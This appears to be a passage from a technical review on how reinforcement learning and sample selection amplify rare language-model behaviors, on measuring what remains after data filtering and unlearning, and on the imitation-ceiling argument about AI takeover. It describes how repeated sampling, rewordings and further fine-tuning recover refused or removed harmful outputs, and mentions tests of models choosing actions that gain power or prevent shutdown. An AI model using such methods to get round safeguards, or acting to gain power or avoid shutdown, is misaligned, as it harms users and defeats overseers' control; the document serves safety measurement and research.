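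*KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on training agents to search document collections, gives a larger example. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, scored 66.0 on TREC-Biogen, which involves writing biomedical reports from many sources, and 85.0 after three rounds of reinforcement learning. For another task, BrowseComp-Plus, the developers sampled eight attempts from the model at each training question and discarded the questions where all eight succeeded or all eight failed. A question that is too hard in one round can therefore become useful in a later one, once the model sometimes answers it correctly.

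### When the first successes are rare

In experiments on factual questions, training could start from behaviors that seemed absent. Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples for each training question and trained separate models on equally large subsets of the questions. Training on questions with no correct answer in the 128 samples produced 83% of the improvement that came from the full training data. Training on questions with 3 to 64 correct answers produced 70%, and training on those with more than 64 produced 31%. Some of the missing answers appeared when the model answered the questions again during training, and they became more common once rewarded.

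These percentages add up to well over 100, so the gains from the subsets must overlap considerably. The 83% measures the improvement from training on the hardest questions alone, not their share of the improvement when all the questions are used.

Training also helped models answer questions about facts it had never rewarded. The trained models correctly answered between 6% and 13% of the test questions that the original model had missed under greedy decoding and in all 128 samples. They correctly answered about 52% of those it had missed under greedy decoding but got right in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples. This supports the idea that the sampling needed to find the first successes can be spread across many prompts.

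No training method made a meaningful difference on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions that the models answered correctly at most 5.4% of the time. Many of the correct answers may be so improbable under these models that they are never sampled during training. An overly strict selector can also limit improvement. When the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, Llama's score on Natural Questions rose only from 30.2% to 32.1%, because the selector rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

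### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes rare successes common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after training. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model (here, the model before reinforcement learning) fails to solve even with many attempts.

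Their main experiments used six sets of mathematics problems. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the trained versions had learned from rewards for correct answers on GSM8K and MATH. Both were sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with no worked examples in the prompts.

The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them on all six problem sets, usually when $k$, the number of samples, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at $k$ = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics with images, although the starting models in those tests had already had further training. In another experiment, training raised single-sample accuracy on the training problems from 26.1%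 to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples.

Such a crossing happens when training makes common solutions more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of samples and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.01%. Average accuracy with one sample rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 51%, because 256 samples now rarely include a solution to the second problem. The real accuracy distributions changed in a similar way, with more problems near 100% after training and more at zero.

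Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole result. Wen and colleagues object that base models reach many correct answers through flawed reasoning. This applies to the mathematics but much less to the programs, which have to pass tests. Yue and colleagues also read the correct answers to GSM8K problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of samples. Of 25 such problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24, and the trained model for 23.

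Temperature explains only part of the narrowing. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Even with the best of them, the trained model's single-sample accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training had captured only part of what repeated sampling could find.

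A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every $k$ tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can give a model new reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning does not take it beyond what its base model can already do.

The result was similar but weaker on factual questions. With one or two samples, the models that Yang and colleagues trained did as well as the originals did with 16 or 32. Their lead was much smaller at $k$ = 256. The researchers conclude that training mostly makes improbable answers easier to obtain and adds few new facts.

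### Agents that use tools

The results differ when a model acts over several turns and can use what it learns in one turn to choose the next step. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to $T$ rounds of search.

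On 100 of these two-step questions, with $T$ = 5, the original model was slightly ahead with one attempt (36.3% to 33.5%). The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led 81% to 77% at 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse.

A third model learned to imitate scripted expert searches for the same 200 training questions and reached only 73%. Its searches had become much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it used about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the one trained by reinforcement learning.

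The agents in *KARL* also improved at every sample budget tested. On TREC-Biogen, the trained model's average best score in two attempts was higher than the original's in 16. On BrowseComp-Plus, where answers are right or wrong, the model after one round of training solved 37.2% of the questions that the original never solved in 16 attempts, in some but not all of its attempts. These questions were not used in training.

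Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested larger sampling budgets in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on programming with test feedback, tool use, database queries and a navigation game called FrozenLake. The trained models stayed ahead up to $k$ = 128, and the result also held for two other algorithms and for command-line tasks.

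The trained models' advantage depended on having enough turns. On the programming task, with eight attempts of up to ten turns each, the smaller trained model solved 59.0% of problems and the original model solved 48.3%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 29.2% and the original 34.0%. This seems to be because training mainly improved recovery from mistakes. Given the same state of a programming task, the trained model made the better next move only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% after the researchers had introduced an error.

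### Whether the budgets were large enough

None of these experiments can show that the original model could never have produced a solution. The last column of the table gives the largest per-sample probability that is still plausible when every attempt at a problem fails. If the probability were any higher, at least one attempt would succeed more than 95% of the time.

| Experiment | Largest $k$ | Result at that $k$ | Largest plausible $p$ after no success |
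|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Minerva | 128 | Original ahead by about 9 points | 2.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, factual questions | 256 | Trained model's lead much smaller | 1.2% |
| Zhai and colleagues, two-step searches | 64 | Trained model ahead by 4 points | 4.6% |
| *KARL*, BrowseComp-Plus | 16 | 37.2% of unsolved questions partly solved | 17% |
| Zhu and colleagues, multi-turn tasks | 128 | Trained model ahead | 2.3% |

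Zhai and colleagues nevertheless claim that their trained model solved problems that the original could not solve "at any sampling budget". They define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. By that definition, training could add hardly anything, since a language model already gives every finite text a positive probability. The test also used only 64 attempts per question, slightly fewer than the 80 the model made at each training question, eight in each of ten passes through the data.

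The 4-point lead is also weak statistical evidence. The trained model solved five questions that the original didn't, and the original solved one that the trained model didn't. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with the model that imitated expert searches, where the split was nine to one. A split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time by chance.

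Chance may also explain part of the movement between categories in *KARL*. Suppose a question has $p$ = 3% and training doesn't change it. All 16 attempts fail 61% of the time, and 16 new attempts would then have a 39% chance of including a success. Some questions would therefore move from unsolved to partly solved by chance. Average accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 44.7% to 59.6%, so the training clearly helped, but this gain doesn't show that the unsolved questions were impossible before.

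The evidence from Zhu and colleagues is the strongest of the three because the lead lasted to 128 attempts on several tasks. But both models sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, which rules out any solution that needs a token with a 5% probability when the alternative has 95%. Testing the original model at a higher temperature and without truncation would be a fairer test of what it can reach.

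On longer tasks, greater reliability can look like a new ability when only a practical number of attempts is made. Suppose a task takes 30 turns, and training raises the chance of getting each turn right from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing the task rises from 0.12% to 21%. With 128 attempts, the trained model almost certainly succeeds at least once, while the original has a 15% chance. The original would need about 2,400 attempts to have a 95% chance. Someone who stops at 128 attempts will therefore see what looks like a new ability, although 10,000 attempts would show that the original model already had it. This may be why agents seem to gain abilities while models that answer in one turn seem only to become more reliable.

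Measurements of probability fit this explanation. On command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that the original model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained model's individual actions than to its own. But it assigned the trained model's complete successful runs a log-probability about 228 nats (329 bits) lower than the trained model did. These figures are for exact texts, and many other texts could complete the same tasks, so the original model's chance of success may be far higher than this gap suggests.

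Yue and colleagues argue that the trained model's solutions were already present in the base model. One piece of their evidence is perplexity, which reflects the average improbability per token. The base model's perplexity was low for the trained model's solutions to two competition problems, as it was for its own likely outputs. But a low average per token doesn't make a long text likely, because small improbabilities add up over many tokens. Their pass@k results are better evidence because they count actual successes.

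The dispute is also unsettled for single-turn problems. Zhu and colleagues cite later work that reports new abilities after longer reinforcement learning, and other work that attributes the apparent gains to recombining existing skills. Longer training could matter because later rounds can build on outputs that the original model would almost never have produced. By the third round of the idealized example, the model is sampling a behavior that appeared once in a million draws from the original. An experiment that finds narrower coverage after one training run doesn't rule out this effect of longer training.

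### Whether the trained model is still an imitator

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model to predict recorded behavior, so the result is still an imitator by definition. However, it now imitates an earlier version of the model combined with a selector, as well as the people who wrote the original training text. If the selector favors something that people write once in a million attempts, a faithful imitator of the model and selector together will write it far more often than people do. The same is true of best-of-n distillation.

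Reinforcement learning is a larger departure, because it rewards results whether or not they resemble anyone's behavior. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the base model, but they don't always. Yue and colleagues left it out of the runs in which they compared six algorithms. When they added a small penalty, accuracy with one sample stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, so at least in that test the penalty didn't preserve the base model's range.

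Calling a system an imitator because it once learned from human text can therefore be misleading about what it will do. Best-of-$n$ can multiply a behavior's probability by at most $n$, but this limit is relative to the current model, which earlier training may have already changed. The four idealized rounds of training with best-of-64 can raise a probability by a factor of up to $2^{24}$, or 24 bits. After those rounds, a developer could allow only one sample per query and still get a behavior that was originally one in a million nearly every time. Comparing the system with its human demonstrators therefore requires counting the selection during training as well as the samples drawn for each query.

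Imitation can also pass on the effects of earlier selection. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the model that solved more problems at every $k$ had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. Such a model needs no selector when it answers, and the last stage of its training may have been pure imitation, even though selection produced the behavior it imitates.

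## What remains after harmful demonstrators are removed, and how to measure it

Training on selected outputs can make a rare behavior common. Removing a harmful behavior's demonstrators from the training data can greatly reduce its per-sample probability, but seldom to zero, and the remaining probability may be too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

### The training data as a mixture

Suppose demonstrator $i$ wrote a share $w_i$ of the training text and shows behavior $B$ with probability $P_i(B \mid x)$ after prompt $x$. If the prompt gives no clue about who is writing, a perfect imitator shows the behavior with probability

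$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(B \mid x)$$

If one demonstrator in 1,000 shows the behavior 10% of the time and the others never do, then $p = 0.001 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$. Removing that demonstrator would reduce $p$ to zero under the formula, but real models don't follow it so exactly, so suppose $p$ falls to $10^{-7}$ instead.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample probability | $10^{-4}$ (13 bits) | $10^{-7}$ (23 bits) |
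| Samples for a 95% chance of at least one instance | 30,000 | 30 million |
| False-positive rate at which 99% of accepted outputs show the behavior | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| Highest possible chance of returning the behavior with 1,000 samples | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Average number of instances in a billion queries | 100,000 | 100 |

Someone who wants the behavior can make up for the removal by drawing 1,000 times as many samples, but their selector's false-positive rate must also be 1,000 times lower. Improving the selector may be harder, because extra samples are easier to buy than accuracy. If the false-positive rate stays at $10^{-6}$, the share of accepted outputs that show the behavior falls from 99% to 9%.

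Real prompts often do give clues about the writer. A perfect imitator then weights each demonstrator by how likely that person was to write the prompt:

$$w_i(x) = \frac{w_i\,P_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(x)}$$

If the harmful demonstrator is 100 times as likely as the others to write a certain prompt, its weight rises from 0.1% to 9%, and $p$ rises from $10^{-4}$ to about 0.9%. Removing the demonstrator matters most for prompts like this. If removal leaves $p$ at $10^{-7}$ here too, it makes the behavior about 90,000 times rarer, compared with 1,000 times on a neutral prompt.

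### Where the remaining probability comes from

The simplest source is text that the filter missed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found documents about dangerous biology using a list of technical terms, which caught about 98% of the relevant documents in its labeled test sets. If $p$ is proportional to the amount of harmful text, catching 98% of that text only reduces $p$ from $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. To reach $10^{-7}$, the filter would have to catch 99.9%. Proportionality is a rough assumption, since a model may fail to learn a fact that appears in very few documents.

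Other people also describe the behavior. A newspaper may print a fraudster's letter to warn its readers, and a novelist may write a convincing one. A filter that removes only the fraudsters' own writing leaves these letters in the data, and a model that learns to predict them learns to write similar ones. Filtering by topic would remove them too, but it would also remove much legitimate text.

A model may also assemble the behavior from skills that the remaining demonstrators show for harmless purposes. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments on fictional facts, models sometimes answered questions that required facts from two different experts. If a harmful task takes seven steps, each familiar from permitted text, and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, it completes all seven in one attempt with probability $10^{-7}$. With 50 candidates per step and a reliable step checker, a system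 would complete all seven 96% of the time. A probability of $10^{-7}$ therefore gives much less protection if it comes from seven moderately unlikely steps than if it comes from one very unlikely idea.

Smoothing contributes the least. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of the probability at each position is noise, spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each token then gets at least $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Smoothing gives about that probability to a behavior that needs a single token none of the remaining demonstrators would write, and about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ to one that needs two such tokens. Truncation usually removes this noise altogether.

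### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and they tested for it with questions on a harmless proxy. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents to a second model, which returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even when the researchers used the milder version throughout.

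The strictest filter lowered accuracy on four-option questions from 43.0% to 35.4%. In a harder version of the test, the model had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the others without seeing the options together. Accuracy on this version fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of random guessing. The average score on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

The 35.4% may overstate what the filtered model had learned, because the wording of the options can reveal the answers. In the original question set, the longest option was correct 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

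A score at chance level doesn't mean that $p$ is close to zero, however. A model can rank a wrong answer highest on every question and still produce the correct one in 1 of every 1,000 samples. These tests show that the top-ranked answer has changed, but they can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-4}$ after filtering from one of $10^{-7}$.

Attempts to restore the knowledge provide better evidence that it was missing. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on text about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after ordinary training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. A little further training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid it, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.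 They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, although collecting suitable text could be expensive.

The filtered models still did well on questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The remaining probability therefore has to be measured with the documents and search tools that users will have. Circuit breaking did impair the models' use of supplied information, so the two methods complement each other. However, none of the tested defenses withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

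Filtering may also work better for knowledge than for conduct. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that, after safety training, their models sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, which a filter can find, whereas being rude or willing to help with a harmful request requires none. This is speculation, but it fits the mixture model, because many ordinary demonstrators are occasionally rude or too obliging.

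### Unlearning after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished one. These methods, called unlearning, adjust the model to stop it from giving certain answers while keeping its other abilities. Researchers have usually tested them with greedy decoding, which produces only one output per prompt. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that such tests can falsely indicate success, and propose measuring the distribution of outputs instead.

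*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model reveals answers it was meant to forget when someone asks the same question many times. One of its benchmarks, TOFU, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The researchers trained a small Llama model on all the answers, then tried to make it forget those about 20 of the authors. For each forgotten question, they drew 200 samples at temperature 1 without truncation, and a second model judged whether each sample gave away the answer. The table shows the estimated chance, in percent, that at least one of $k$ samples did so. The calculation is the same as for pass@k, but here a high score is bad.

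| Model | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 16 | $k$ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| NPO+ENT | 24.6 | 58.9 | 76.4 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The last five rows are unlearning methods. LoUK seems to have removed most of the knowledge when judged by a single sample, but with 128 samples the answer appears for 60% of the questions. NPO+ENT, proposed by Scholten and colleagues, makes the model's outputs less varied. In this test it leaked slightly more than plain NPO.

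Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the second row of the table makes this harder to accept as a general claim. A model that had never seen the 20 fictional authors still answered 62% of the questions correctly within 128 samples. It presumably guessed many of them, since a question about an author's field or parents' occupations has a limited number of plausible answers. The judging model may also have accepted some wrong answers, which is more likely when it checks up to 128 samples per question.

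A news-article example from the same paper shows how easily a guess can be mistaken for a leak. The question was what number had replaced 666 on a Polish bus route, and the answer was 669. A model that had not been trained on the article also gave 669 in at least one of 64 samples.

The fairest comparison is therefore with the model that never learned the answers. At $k$ = 128, GradDiff scores 21 points higher than that model and NPO 12 points higher, which suggests that these methods left some of the knowledge behind. LoUK scores two points lower, so its average score is no evidence of remaining knowledge, although LoUK may still leak individual answers that are hard to guess.

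RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning, finds the answers that still leak and trains against those too. It scores far below the model that never learned the answers, which means it produces fewer correct answers than ignorant guessing would. RULE therefore probably taught the model to avoid the right answers instead of erasing them. This may work just as well when users can only draw samples, but further training might undo avoidance more easily than it could restore missing knowledge. RULE did less well on the news articles, where its average score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.15 with one sample to 0.68 with 128.

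Decoding settings can hide leaks. With top-p at 0.2, the TOFU scores hardly rose with more samples, even at temperature 1. At this setting, top-p keeps only the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 20%, so repeated samples are nearly identical. Developers who test only with strict truncation therefore learn little about what users could obtain without it.

The row for the model whose training data never contained the answers is close to a measurement of pass@k after filtering. But 128 samples are far too few to detect a probability of $10^{-7}$, and guessing accounts for much of the score. Neither this experiment nor O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice scores show whether thousands or millions of samples would recover a complex harmful behavior after filtering.

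### What a run of failures can establish

If $n$ independent samples all fail to show a behavior, the developer can set an upper limit on $p$. Setting the chance of $n$ failures, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To establish that removal has reduced a behavior to $10^{-7}$ or less, a developer needs 30 million samples without a success.

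The limit assumes that the judge detects every instance. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to $6/n$. The limit also applies only to the prompt and decoding settings tested. If every sample uses a new random prompt, the limit applies to the average $p$ over such prompts, and a few of them may have a much higher $p$.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior a single sample can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark. Developers had trained all five models to refuse such requests, but the researchers did not try to remove any knowledge from them. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one answer a judging model rated harmful.

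| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The judge's mistakes could account for some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaves. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must be lower than that, at most about one in 50,000 if the errors are spread evenly over the requests. But error rates can differ between models, so human readers need to check the higher figures for the others.

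### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities without waiting for rare outputs to appear. They sample from an altered model that shows the behavior more often, called the proposal, and correct for the alteration afterwards. If $P$ is the original model and $Q$ the proposal, the estimate from $n$ samples is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in B]$$

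The last factor is 1 if the sample shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The ratio in front of it gives less weight to an output that the proposal produces more often than the original model does.

Suppose the original model shows a behavior once in ten million samples and the proposal shows it in 10% of samples. Among 1,000 samples from the proposal, about 100 show the behavior. If each of those 100 has a weight of $10^{-6}$, the weights add up to $10^{-4}$, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct $10^{-7}$. The estimate would typically be within about 10% of the true value. Plain sampling would need a billion draws for similar accuracy.

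In practice the weights vary. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the original model can, but a single estimate may be far too low. Suppose half of the behavior's probability belongs to a type of answer that the proposal produces only once in a million samples. A thousand samples will almost certainly miss that type, so the estimate will usually be about half the true value, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

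To keep the weights moderate, Angell and colleagues built their proposals from the original model. They shifted its internal activations towards harmful answers, chose the strength of the shift on a subset of the requests, and blended the altered model with the original. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading questions.

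This agreement is little evidence for the paper's estimates well below $10^{-4}$, some of which are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, because the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling had found nothing. Even estimates from plain sampling are uncertain when successes are few. Ten successes in 10,000 samples are compatible with any probability between about 0.0005 and 0.0018.

The method also requires access to the model's internals. It may work less well after filtering, because shifting a model's activations can make it more willing to answer but can't easily supply knowledge it never learned. A developer could instead use as the proposal an unfiltered model with the same vocabulary. Researchers could try this with the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. However, the two models may assign very different probabilities to the same text, in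 which case a few samples with enormous weights would dominate the estimate.

An estimate for one wording of a request can be a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests, each in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safeguards. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original request and 0.19 with the worst rewording, about 200,000 times higher. A developer who measured only the original wording after removal could easily and wrongly conclude that the behavior had almost disappeared.

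### Forecasting the worst of many queries

No developer can test every wording. Jones and colleagues instead forecast how high the probability will be for the worst of many queries, using a much smaller test set. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest values follow a simple pattern. In their version, if $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then

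$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-b}$$

for large $n$ and positive constants $C$ and $b$. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous in 10,000 has $10^{-2}$ and the most dangerous in 100,000 has $10^{-1}$. A behavior that looked negligible in the test would then be easy to obtain with one of the queries that users send.

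The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for information about dangerous substances, mostly measuring the probability of a single harmful sentence. They fitted the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, then predicted the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

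The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders. It forecast too low 72% of the time, and the extreme-value method still did so 34% of the time. In a safety test, forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high because it gives false reassurance.

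In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Three quarters of the time, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how system prompts would affect a model's choice between two actions, one of which would increase its power or prevent its shutdown. These forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

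All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model violate this assumption, and so do users who find new applications for the model. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the pattern may not continue to a billion. Forecasts of pass@k have the same weakness.

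Angell and colleagues combined the two methods by forecasting from their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given risk level, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first. The rewordings were also split at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can predict risk for entirely new requests.

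### Occurring somewhere and being available on demand

A behavior can be too rare for any single user to be likely to see and still occur every day across all users. If each query gets one answer, the expected number of instances is the sum of each query's probability of producing the behavior. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one instance the aggregate risk, and point out that it can be high even when no single query is dangerous. Their forecasts of this risk from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In the removal example, a billion queries with a probability of $10^{-7}$ each produce about 100 instances, but a user who draws 1,000 samples has at most a 0.01% chance of seeing one.

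The number of instances depends on the average $p$ over all the queries people send, whereas availability on demand depends on the highest $p$ that one user can find. Two models can have the same average but very different maximums. Suppose one model has $p = 10^{-7}$ on every query, while the other has $p = 0.1$ on one query in a million and zero on the rest. Both produce about 100 instances in a billion queries. For a 95% chance of seeing the behavior, a user needs 30 million samples from the first model but only 29 from the second if they know the right query.

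Which of the two matters more depends on how the behavior does harm. Dangerous instructions do little harm if they reach someone who neither wants nor recognizes them, so the main concern is whether someone who wants them can get them reliably. An action that takes effect immediately, such as deleting a company's records, can do harm the first time it occurs, without anyone selecting it. Reducing $p$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-7}$ prevents 999 out of every 1,000 such accidents, but a system that handles a billion queries at the lower rate would still cause about 100.

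## The human-level ceiling argument once sampling and selection are added

Developers can filter out demonstrators who show a harmful behavior, but the ceiling argument concerns acts that no demonstrator has ever shown. Cohen and Hutter apply it to the most extreme of these, which is to gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A good imitator acts as its demonstrators would.
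2. No demonstrator would do X.
3. Therefore the imitator almost never does X.

Most of their paper answers six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In most of these, a goal-directed process inside the imitator takes over its behavior. None of the six involves choosing among samples.

The human-level ceiling applies to a deployed system only if we also assume that the system returns an ordinary sample from the imitator. Best-of-n selection violates this assumption. It also requires a more accurate imitator, because one that is accurate enough for single samples can be far too inaccurate when a selector chooses from 10,000.

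### The direction of the error

Training does make an imitator resemble its demonstrators, but only in one of two possible senses. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, sets out the standard equivalence. A learner that maximizes the average log-probability of the demonstrators' actions also minimizes the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the imitator:

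$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, I) = \sum_y D(y) \log \frac{D(y)}{I(y)}$$

$D$ is the demonstrators' distribution and $I$ is the imitator's. Each term is weighted by $D(y)$, so an act that demonstrators never take adds nothing to the sum. Giving such an act probability increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for acts that demonstrators do take. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(I \,\|\, D)$, weights each term by the imitator's probability instead, and it is infinite if the imitator can do anything that demonstrators never do.

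Suppose an imitator copies its demonstrators exactly 99.9% of the time and does something none of them would do the other 0.1% of the time. The divergence that training minimizes is $\log(1/0.999)$, or 0.001 nats, while the reverse divergence is infinite. Someone who reads 100 ordinary samples has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if the selector prefers the acts no demonstrator would take, best-of-10,000 returns one of them 99.995% of the time.

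A low training divergence offers some protection. If the divergence on a prompt is $\varepsilon$ nats, the imitator's total probability for acts that demonstrators never take is at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, or roughly $\varepsilon$. Selection among $n$ samples can raise this to at most about $n\varepsilon$. To keep the chance below one in a million with 10,000 samples, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below $10^{-10}$ nats for the whole answer. Nobody could confirm a divergence that small for human text, because the measured loss also includes the demonstrators' own unpredictability, which nobody knows to that precision.

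On prompts unlike those in the training data, $\varepsilon$ itself can be large. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that for any amount of training data, there are tasks on which no learner is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's distribution. Whatever distribution the learner predicts on an unseen prompt, some possible demonstrator would never give one of the answers to which the learner assigns positive probability, so the reverse divergence for that demonstrator is infinite.

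This also weakens the guarantee for quantilizers if they sample from a learned imitator. The guarantee then limits expected harm only to a multiple of the imitator's harm, which may be much greater than the demonstrators'. Carey restates a theorem of Taylor's that if a strategy ever takes an action the demonstrators never take, knowing that the demonstrators do little harm on average sets no limit on how badly the strategy can perform.

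A developer can train a model to minimize the reverse KL divergence if the teacher is available during training. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies learners that receive the teacher's feedback in situations they reach themselves. This is practical when the teacher is another model because a program can read its probabilities, whereas people can't report how likely they would have been to write a given sentence.

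Even then, a small reverse divergence rules out an act only if the teacher's probability of doing it is exactly zero. If the teacher does something once in a trillion attempts, a reverse divergence of 0.001 nats still allows the imitator to do it once in about 17,000 attempts.

### Why an ideal predictor leaves room for new behavior

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, shows that even an ideal predictor of human behavior has good reason to give some probability to acts no human would take. The paper covers agents trained by reward with the usual KL penalty for moving away from a base model that imitates people. The penalty uses the safer direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{base})$, so it strongly discourages acts to which the base model gives very low probability. However, a small divergence from the base model doesn't guarantee a small divergence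 from the people it imitates. If the people never take some action, but the agent and the base model both take it occasionally, the agent can match the base model exactly while its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

The main theorem is about a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about its demonstrators, weighting each by how well it has predicted their actions so far. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that can make such predictions. A program of $L$ bits starts with weight $2^{-L}$, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction.

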